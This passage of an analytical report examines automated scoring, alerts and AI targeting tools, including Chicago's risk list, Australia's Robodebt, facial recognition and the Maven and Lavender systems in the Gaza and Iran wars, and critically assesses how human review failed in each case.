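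No public evidence indicates that software chose the boats. The military's announcements usually cite intelligence and a known smuggling route, and they include a short video of the explosion but no evidence of the cargo. A boat's route alone is weak evidence of smuggling because fishing boats and ferries use the same waters. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived one strike have sued the government, as have the families of two Trinidadians who died in another.

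Official casualty figures do not help test the intelligence behind the strikes. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon counted no civilian deaths in the boat strikes. If the government classifies everyone aboard as an enemy combatant before it fires, it can report no civilian deaths without investigating who was killed. But Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, wrote in September 2026 that the strikes plausibly amount to crimes against humanity.

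The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing whether the military followed its six-phase targeting procedure, though the review does not cover legality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026) adds that the review will examine how targets were developed. That could reveal how strong the intelligence was before each strike but not, by itself, how often it was wrong. The Coast Guard can measure the error rate because it still stops suspected boats in the eastern Pacific without lethal force, and crews who board a boat find out who is on it and whether it is carrying drugs.

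## Scores, data matches and alerts that tell officials whom to pursue

Around 2010, police forces and welfare agencies began to adopt software that infers or predicts wrongdoing from arrest histories, tax data, lists of stolen cars or the outline of an object in a video. The software gives an official a score, a data match or an alert, and the official usually keeps the formal power to decide how to respond. People it wrongly flags can normally complain afterwards, unlike the victims of a mistaken drone strike, so courts and inspectors have been able to reconstruct several of these failures step by step.

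### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the names of 426 people it considered at very high risk of gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model behind this Strategic Subjects List. The first version used only two counts to predict who would be murdered. One was the number of people whom police had arrested with the subject and who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of later victims one step further away, whom police had arrested with someone they had also arrested with the subject. The model covered five years and gave recent arrests more weight.

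Each extra link raised the predicted risk by more than the last. In early tests, the predicted odds of being murdered for people with many links were thousands of times those of the general public. These extreme odds were probably an artefact of the fitted curve, and the developers capped the score at "500+". A central police office then reviewed the scores, added its own intelligence and decided who went on the list, leaving off some people with high scores.

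Those omissions gave researchers a comparison group, which they needed because the department would not assign people to the list at random. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out.

| Group | People | Murdered within a year |
|---|---|---|
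| On the list | 426 | 0.7% |
| Arrested before and linked to a homicide victim, but not on the list | 17,754 | 0.4% |
| Arrested before, with no such link | 855,527 | 0.029% |
| No criminal record | Almost 2 million | 0.003% |

The model did identify people at high risk, since those it listed were 233 times as likely to be murdered as residents without a record. But only three of the 405 victims were on the list, so protecting all 426 listed people perfectly would have prevented less than 1 per cent of the city's murders.

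The list did not measurably protect the people on it either, who were as likely to be shot or murdered as similar people the police had left off. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when the list came out, but the decline had begun earlier. Saunders and colleagues found drops at least as large when they tested false start dates in the preceding months.

Police were, however, 2.88 times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting as a comparable unlisted one. This comparison rests on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Listed people also had more recorded contact with officers, but this did not account for the extra arrests. The department attributed them to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. This means officers were using a forecast of who would be killed to identify suspects, though Saunders and colleagues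 acknowledge that it may have helped to catch more of the people responsible.

Commanders received no specific instructions about the list, and nobody mentioned it in more than two-thirds of the 48 management presentations the researchers observed. Most districts told officers to contact the people on it. One of the 22 districts sent a commander and someone from a non-profit organisation to people's homes to warn them of the danger and offer services.

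The programme later grew far beyond the pilot. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, because the model now covered everyone police had arrested in the previous four years. Its inputs included age at the latest arrest, arrests for weapons and violence, and past incidents as a victim of a shooting or assault. From these it estimated a person's risk of becoming a "party to violence", as victim or offender, within 18 months, so a commander could not tell from a high score whether the person needed protection or watching. People arrested only for a minor, non-violent offence could get a score, but gunshot victims with no arrests were left out.

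The scores also spread to people who had little idea what they meant. From March 2015, officers mentioned them in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. District commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for choosing people for tougher prosecution, and someone who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges if later arrested. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, police also used the scores to pick people for targeted busts. One commander estimated that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16.3 per cent as confirmed members. The scores counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person, and the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019.

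The developers claimed that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department announced that it was already using the fifth. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for it.

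### How Robodebt invented income

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no statistical model at all. It went wrong on a division.

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office held only the total that each employer reported for a period, which could be the whole financial year. Before 2015, welfare officials compared the two sets of records and manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little work by officials as possible. According to an overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), recipients were sent a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online.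 If a recipient gave no explanation, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and told the recipient to repay any benefit they would not have qualified for on that averaged income.

Suppose a single woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit from January to June. She reports everything correctly, but her employer records the job as lasting the full financial year. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000 for each.

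YourLifeChoices (2017) lists the benefit rules from September of that year. A single person without children received A$538.80 a fortnight. The first A$104 of income made no difference, each dollar from there to A$254 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above that reduced it by 60 cents. Applied to the whole half-year, those rules turn an income of A$1,000 into this reduction:

$$0.50 \times (254 - 104) + 0.60 \times (1{,}000 - 254) = 522.60$$

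| January to June | With her real income | With averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$538.80 | A$16.20 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,004.40 | A$210.60 |
| Benefit she received | A$7,004.40 | A$7,004.40 |
| Debt | None | A$6,793.80 |

The government could add a 10 per cent penalty, another A$679.38. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but she claimed nothing in those months, so the two errors do not cancel out. If the employer had reported the correct dates, the system would have spread her income over those six months and found no debt.

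She could in principle have stopped the debt by producing payslips, but in the pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. It also asked for evidence from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some recipients logged in and confirmed the employer's figure because it was the right total for the year, and the system then averaged it. This resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts unless somebody vetoes it, but here the person accused held the veto.

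Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided this problem by not mentioning averaging and by falsely stating that the way of assessing income would not change. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, told the ANU Reporter that he had warned of the mistake in 2017 and had thought at the time that the government "can't possibly have done that".

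The government eventually admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money that, she said, he did not owe. The government promised to withdraw the debts, refund the payments and pay a further A$112 million in a settlement. The judge thought the unlawful claims were more likely the result of a massive blunder than of a conspiracy.

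The Royal Commission, which had far more documents, came to a harsher view in 2023. It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The claimants' law firm appealed against the first settlement, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The firm expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government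 at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies that automate decisions give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would probably have been enough to expose Robodebt, because anyone who has done casual work can see that dividing annual income by 26 doesn't show what a person earned in a given fortnight. Publication would have helped less in Chicago, where the problem was how officers used the scores.

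### Plates, faces and the people who stop them

An alert from a plate reader or live facial recognition is a much more limited claim than a risk score. It indicates that a particular car or person on a list is there now, which an officer can check on the spot.

A plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and looks it up on a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles. A match sends an alert to a patrol car. In March 2009 a reader in San Francisco misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's dark red Lexus, producing the number of a stolen grey truck. The officer who received the alert could not read the plate in the blurry photograph, so he radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it was on the list. A sergeant further along the road heard the exchange and stopped Green without reading the plate himself. Officers pointed guns at her, handcuffed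 her and made her kneel. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful, since an officer could have prevented it by looking at the plate.

A system can also match a plate to the wrong vehicle when the camera has read the number correctly. In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, out of their car at gunpoint and made the children lie face down in a car park. The number on her Colorado plate matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city paid $1.9 million in 2024 to settle the case.

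Live facial recognition uses measurements of the face instead of a number plate. Software compares each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people and raises an alert when the similarity exceeds a threshold. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 it had scanned about 3.1 million faces in 203 deployments. These produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which the force counted as false, and led to 962 arrests.

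The force described this as an error rate of 0.0003 per cent, the share of all faces that produced a false alert. For a person about to be stopped, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, about one in 208. That is still very good, because people on the watchlist do walk past the cameras and the force sets a high threshold. The SKYNET courier program might have achieved only one correct flag in a hundred. The count is the force's own, though, and it leaves out wanted people whom the system missed. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is too few cases to measure bias but enough to justify looking for it. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found in 2023 that false matches fell more heavily on Black people when operators lowered the threshold.

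The harm a false alert does depends on how officers respond to it. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when a police facial recognition system wrongly matched him. By his account, officers held him for almost half an hour and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. The documents were better evidence of his identity than the match, but he had to persuade officers who had begun by relying on the match.

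### A bag of crisps outside a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had eaten a bag of Doritos and put the empty packet in his pocket. Software from Omnilert, which scans footage from a school's security cameras for firearms, flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Police arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon, and an officer later showed him the picture that had set off the alert.

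The district's security staff had already reviewed the alert, seen no weapon and cancelled it, according to the school's letter to families. The principal, Katie Smith, had also received the alert but did not realise it had been cancelled. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support.

Omnilert acknowledged a false positive but said that its process had worked as intended, by getting a possible threat in front of people quickly. That is right in the narrow sense that a reviewer received the image and made the correct decision. But the alert went to the principal at the same time, so she could call for police without waiting for that decision. A school could send alerts only to the reviewers and pass on those they confirm. That would delay the warning by some seconds in a real shooting, which is presumably why a school might prefer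 to alert everyone at once. If it does, the cancellation has to reach everyone who got the alert, including any officers already on their way.

### When advice amounts to a decision

A reviewer can stop a mistake only if they have evidence beyond the machine's output and the next step waits for their review. The San Francisco dispatcher had no such evidence. The Baltimore reviewers had it, but police responded without waiting for them.

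Following the system's output is also usually safer for an official's career, even when the official doubts it. An officer who wrongly dismisses a gun alert may have let children die, while one who acts on a false alert can say that the system raised it. The software's designers can therefore call it advisory and be formally correct, even though officials act on almost every flag.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this gap in a case about credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. In December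 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

That is a sensible test because it depends on what happens to people rather than on who formally makes the decision. An auditor could apply it by counting how often officials depart from the output. It may be hard to apply when they depart from it only sometimes, and the ruling does not define "strongly". The ruling remains the leading interpretation of the rule. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the underlying article. The ruling does not directly apply to police work, which falls under a separate directive with a similar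 restriction.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Because the ban concerns predictions about people, it generally does not cover maps of where burglaries are likely.

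Much depends on how judges read "solely". A police force with a list like Chicago's first could argue that the ban did not apply, both because the list predicted who would be a victim and because the police added their own intelligence before issuing it. If judges read the word as they did in the credit case, a token review would not exempt such a list, but under a literal reading a force could avoid the ban by adding one more input. The Act's drafters were right to make concrete facts the dividing line, since having a friend who was arrested and later murdered is not evidence that someone has committed a crime.

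### What a flag is good for

Officials choose whom to pursue with or without software, but an officer's hunch leaves no record to audit. The Metropolitan Police can publish its false alerts because the system logs them, while nobody has a comparable count of how often officers stop someone because they think they recognise him. A plate match also gives an officer a specific reason to stop one car instead of any driver who looks suspicious. As with speed cameras, innocent drivers benefit only if matches replace discretionary stops.

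Data matching can be defended in the same way. Before 2015, Australia had a reasonable version that used the same tax records and found the same discrepancies as the later scheme. Officials asked questions about a discrepancy and raised a debt only if the answers supported one. This method recovered less money per official, but officials checked the cases with the largest gaps, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably already yielded most of the real overpayments.

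Saunders and colleagues point out that false positives matter less when the response is harmless and cheap. Offering help to 426 people at 233 times the ordinary risk of murder could be worthwhile even though more than 99 per cent of them would have survived the year anyway. Sending the police after the same 426 would be much harder to defend. The accuracy a system needs therefore depends on how officials use its output, and officials in Chicago repeatedly changed how they used the scores without testing whether the scores were accurate enough for each new use.

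### Robots that carry force

Police machines that physically use force are still rare, and people control them closely. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and detonated the explosive. People decided to kill him, as with the Reaper strikes, but this was apparently the first time that American police had killed someone with a robot.

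In Dallas, the robot let officers kill the gunman without exposing themselves to his fire. When officers are protected in this way, they are less able to justify shooting a suspect on the usual ground that an officer nearby is in immediate danger. The Dallas gunman had already killed five people and was threatening to kill more, but a police department that owns such a robot may use it against someone it could have waited out. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, and reversed the decision a week later after protests.

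Earlier that year Axon, which makes the Taser, had announced plans for a remotely operated stun-gun drone to stop school shootings. Nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project. A drone already inside a school could reach a pupil within seconds of an alert, leaving far less time for a cancellation like the one in Baltimore.

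## Target lists made by software

Armed forces use software to help choose what to bomb, much as the police use scores and alerts. A military decision-support system proposes targets, and an officer makes the formal decision. Because the system carries no weapon, rules on autonomous weapons may not cover it. But the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology noted in 2022 that such software can play a key role in identifying targets, and so raises many of the same ethical issues as a machine that fires.

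### From drone video to a proposed strike

By 2017 American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software review some of it. Engineers trained the software on images in which people had labelled objects such as trucks and buildings, and it learned to mark similar objects in new footage. An analyst still had to decide whether a marked truck mattered.

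Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the project grew into the Maven Smart System, a product of the American software company Palantir. The system now supports almost every step of an attack:

1. *Merging data.* The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.
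2. *Detecting objects or scoring people.* Image software marks anything that resembles, for example, a missile launcher. Systems that look for people score phone records and other data instead, as the NSA's SKYNET program did.
3. *Ranking.* A commander can ask for all the radar stations or missile batteries in an area and have the software order them by importance.
4. *Pairing a target with a weapon.* The software works out which unit is best placed to attack and proposes a munition and a direction of approach.
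5. *Approval.* A person accepts or rejects the proposal, and a crew carries out the strike.

After the strike, the software can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. The model quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

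The detection step makes many mistakes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a 2024 report that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then. Analysts can also correct some of its errors by looking at the picture, but a score that software assigns to a person is harder to check.

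Errors also carry forward from one step to the next. If a record wrongly labels a building as a barracks, the software can rank the building sensibly, choose a suitable missile and supply exact coordinates, and the strike will still hit the wrong building.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used at least two such systems in Gaza. One of them, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. The Conversation summarises a 2023 report by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, in which a former intelligence officer said the system helped to create "a mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, the Israeli military's former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where intelligence staff had previously found about 50 a year.

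Lavender is a program that proposes people as targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets. They said the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in everyone else. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024), and people with high scores became potential targets. The training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a listed man went home, often to his family.

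The officers gave three figures that other outlets have often repeated. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names. A military check of a sample found that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender identified as militants were not militants. Early in the war, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Longreads (2024) quotes one source who called the human role a "rubber stamp".

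Suppose the officers' figures are right and apply to the whole list. Reviewing it would have taken

$$37{,}000 \times 20 \text{ seconds} = 740{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 206 \text{ hours}$$

Twenty officers could have finished checking the list in little more than ten hours each. At half an hour per name, they would have needed about 925 hours each, or 23 working weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list, and checking that a target was male would have cleared hardly any of them. The 10 per cent is a share of the people flagged, unlike SKYNET's 0.18 per cent. The 3,700 is not an estimate of mistaken killings, because the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on homes.

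The Israeli military disputed much of this account. It told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it described the computer's output as advisory and said people made the key decisions. But Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

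Later evidence supports parts of the officers' account. The Guardian found a video of a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described software that used a group's known members to find people who resembled them. He said Israel had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that people made the final decisions. In December 2024 the Washington Post also described Lavender as a program that predicts how likely a Palestinian is to be a militant. The military's denial that it used software to make such predictions is therefore hard to accept. The figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 10 per cent appear to come only from the officers, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims.

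### Where commanders set the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score, from 1 to 100, puts a person on a list. One of the officers told Abraham that the number of names changed constantly because it depended on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. When the definition widened, he said, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. In an invented example, the software ranks people well but imperfectly, and a commander can choose among three thresholds.

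| Lowest score on the list | Names | Militants | People wrongly listed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 32,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 12,000 names, half of them wrong. The error rate for the whole list obscures this because names with higher scores are more often correct, which lowers the average. An error rate measured at 80 would also be too low for the list at 70, so a military that quotes an error rate should state the threshold.

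The threshold sets how much doubt the military will accept before it kills someone, so choosing it is a policy decision. Yet a commander who wants more targets can change it in the software without announcing a new policy. An officer who reviews one name at a time may not notice the change, because the officer sees only that the person is on the list.

A second threshold was the number of bystanders the army would accept killing in a strike. Abraham's sources said that early in the war it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, a limit they had rarely approached in earlier wars. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said they were lawful. Commanders set this limit, and it would have done great harm with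 a handwritten list too, but officers could apply it far more often because software supplied tens of thousands of names.

Commanders also used standards of proof before they had software, but these were usually vague. If the threshold is a number, an inspector could ask who lowered it, when and why. Armed forces have a fair reason not to publish the number, since an enemy could use it to avoid detection, but this doesn't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee or a military inspector with the right clearance.

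### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They had hit 5,500 by 11 March and more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to the White House figures that Klare cites. That is an average of about 340 a day.

*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Two people familiar with the system told the Post that Maven and Claude together had made it possible to do battle planning during the fighting, when it used to take weeks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

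No public document shows how many of the targets the software found and how many came from analysts. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and analysts already had long lists of fixed sites such as bases and factories. Albergotti's sources said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. These accounts could both be right if the software drew many of its suggestions from records that analysts had written years earlier, and then ranked them. In that case, the software would have sped up the selection, but people would have found most of the targets.

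The language model's role is even harder to establish. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time because it refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing its model with rivals' products. A target list that an officer approves is not a fully autonomous weapon, so Anthropic's restriction does not seem to have prevented this use.

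In June the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for a person to start each one. Stanley said the network would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. But agents could take over much of what people do before that decision, such as asking for a list, comparing sources and requesting a plan of attack. The military had also revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage AI that starts an action while a person monitors it, according to the same story.

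### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. A United Nations fact-finding mission also put the death toll at 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

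The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the building gained a fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, all visible from above. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military in its database of possible targets. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that record to produce the coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images.

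The military had several chances to notice that the site had changed. An intelligence analyst spotted some of the changes as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The analyst recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so anyone who later looked up the site in that database found only the old label.

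The targeting platform also contained warnings that some records were years out of date. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report from July in which two sources said senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency". According to the same report, analysts had updated records on mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached many of the fixed sites (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialists assessed the school before the strike.

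The evidence about AI's role has changed over the year. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, since analysts had failed to notice the new walls or record publicly available information about the school. In September, however, Bloomberg published an investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which covers the same investigation.

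Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the attack, the company built tools to look for signs that a proposed target should be ruled out.

No published official finding establishes that AI played a part in the strike. The Pentagon had still not released its report in late October, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. None of the reporting claims that software ordered or carried out the strike.

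Bloomberg's sources give a plausible account in which a person wrote the wrong label and Maven passed it on. Just Security calls this possibility laundering, because an old record can look like a new result once a modern system displays it. Some officers apparently assumed that the software checked the age and consistency of its data, while its manufacturer considered that the military's job.

The school might well have been on the list without Maven. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on it. In 1999, long before anyone used AI in this way, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after planners relied on an outdated map. But a faster process makes such mistakes more likely to get through, because people have less time to question old records.

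A database error does not excuse an attacker under the law, because those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, as Just Security explains. Relying on a ten-year-old label for a fixed building that anyone could see in commercial satellite images is hard to reconcile with that duty. Whether the strike was also a war crime is disputed. The Just Security article argues that a war crime generally requires intent, which a mistaken record would not show, while the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed one.

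### What the officer approves

Lavender and Maven automate steps that come before a strike, but neither fires a weapon. A Tomahawk cruise missile, the kind that hit Minab, steers itself, but to a location people have given it.

| Step | Lavender, as the officers described it | Maven in the Iran war, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the data | Software | Software |
| Find candidates | Software scored people and reported when they were at home | Software suggested sites, at least partly from analysts' older records |
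| Rank them | Software, by score | Software, by criteria that commanders chose |
| Choose a weapon | Officers, partly by the suspect's importance | Software proposed a unit and munition |
| Approve the strike | An officer, after about 20 seconds | A commander, after legal review |
| Carry it out | Aircrew | The crew of a ship or aircraft |

On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, both systems are at about level 5 for the decision to strike, because a person must approve it. The Pentagon can therefore say accurately that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In the US process, lawyers review a target, and a three-star commander usually has to sign off on it.

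Supporters add that more automation could protect civilians. Software could quickly compare every building proposed as a target with recent satellite images and public maps, and could catch details that a person may overlook, such as a new wall. Reuters found the Minab school even in Iranian business listings. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, and such a check would probably have flagged the school.

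Critics reply that approval is becoming a weaker check. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, told The National that it could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias. An officer with 340 proposals a day has little time to question any of them. Albergotti, who thinks AI may prove safer overall, also worries that reviewers will not keep up with the software or will give in to pressure to approve its proposals.

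Supporters are right that software could find many bad records with little effort, but another automated flag would help only if someone had to resolve it before a strike could go ahead. At Minab, the system had already flagged its records as old, and commanders disregarded the warnings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the early Project Maven, told the Post that supplying current and accurate data was the biggest challenge, and that checks on proposed targets mattered more as the pace of a war increased.

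When software saves an armed force time, the force can check each target more carefully or attack more targets. On the available evidence, Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran mostly chose to attack more. They had military reasons to do so, because fast, repeated strikes can destroy missile launchers before they fire and keep an enemy from repairing its defences. This can save lives on the attacker's side.

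Careful checking would not necessarily have slowed targeting much. If an analyst needed an hour to compare a site with current images, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one working week, and the two countries had already spent thousands of hours preparing their lists. Keeping up with 340 targets a day would have taken about 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Haste is also hardest to justify for fixed sites, which analysts checked last. A missile launcher may move within minutes, but a naval base stays in place while an analyst checks a recent photograph of the building next door.

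## Weapons that find and attack a target after launch

Officers who approve a building on a list like Maven's know what the missile should hit and roughly when, but soldiers who launch certain loitering munitions do not. These soldiers pick an area, a period and a type of target, and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to that type. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which traced its concerns about autonomous weapons to the fact that the user does not choose the specific target, or the exact time or place of the attack.

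### A weapon that listens for radar

Israel pioneered these weapons. During its 1982 war in Lebanon it had great success against air-defence batteries with a combination of decoy drones and missiles that home in on radar signals. But a crew can defeat such a missile by switching its radar off, because the missile stays in the air only briefly. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, can circle until the crew switches the radar on again. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the stages of an attack:

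1. Operators program the area in which the weapon may attack and the kinds of radar it should look for.
2. The Harpy flies there by satellite navigation or along a preset route.
3. It turns on a receiver that listens for radar signals.
4. If a signal matches, it dives at the source. Some versions also rank the signals, and go on to secondary targets if they can't find the preferred one.
5. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself.

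The latest version of the Harpy in the survey can wait in the air for nine hours. A radar crew that keeps its radar off for that long is safe from the Harpy but can do little against aircraft, so the weapon can suppress air defences without hitting anything.

The Harpy's target profile is narrow and easy to specify, because a radar sends out pulses at certain frequencies and intervals that an engineer can write down as numbers, and few other things produce the same signal. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn remarked, in an article that Rešlová reprints, that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack.

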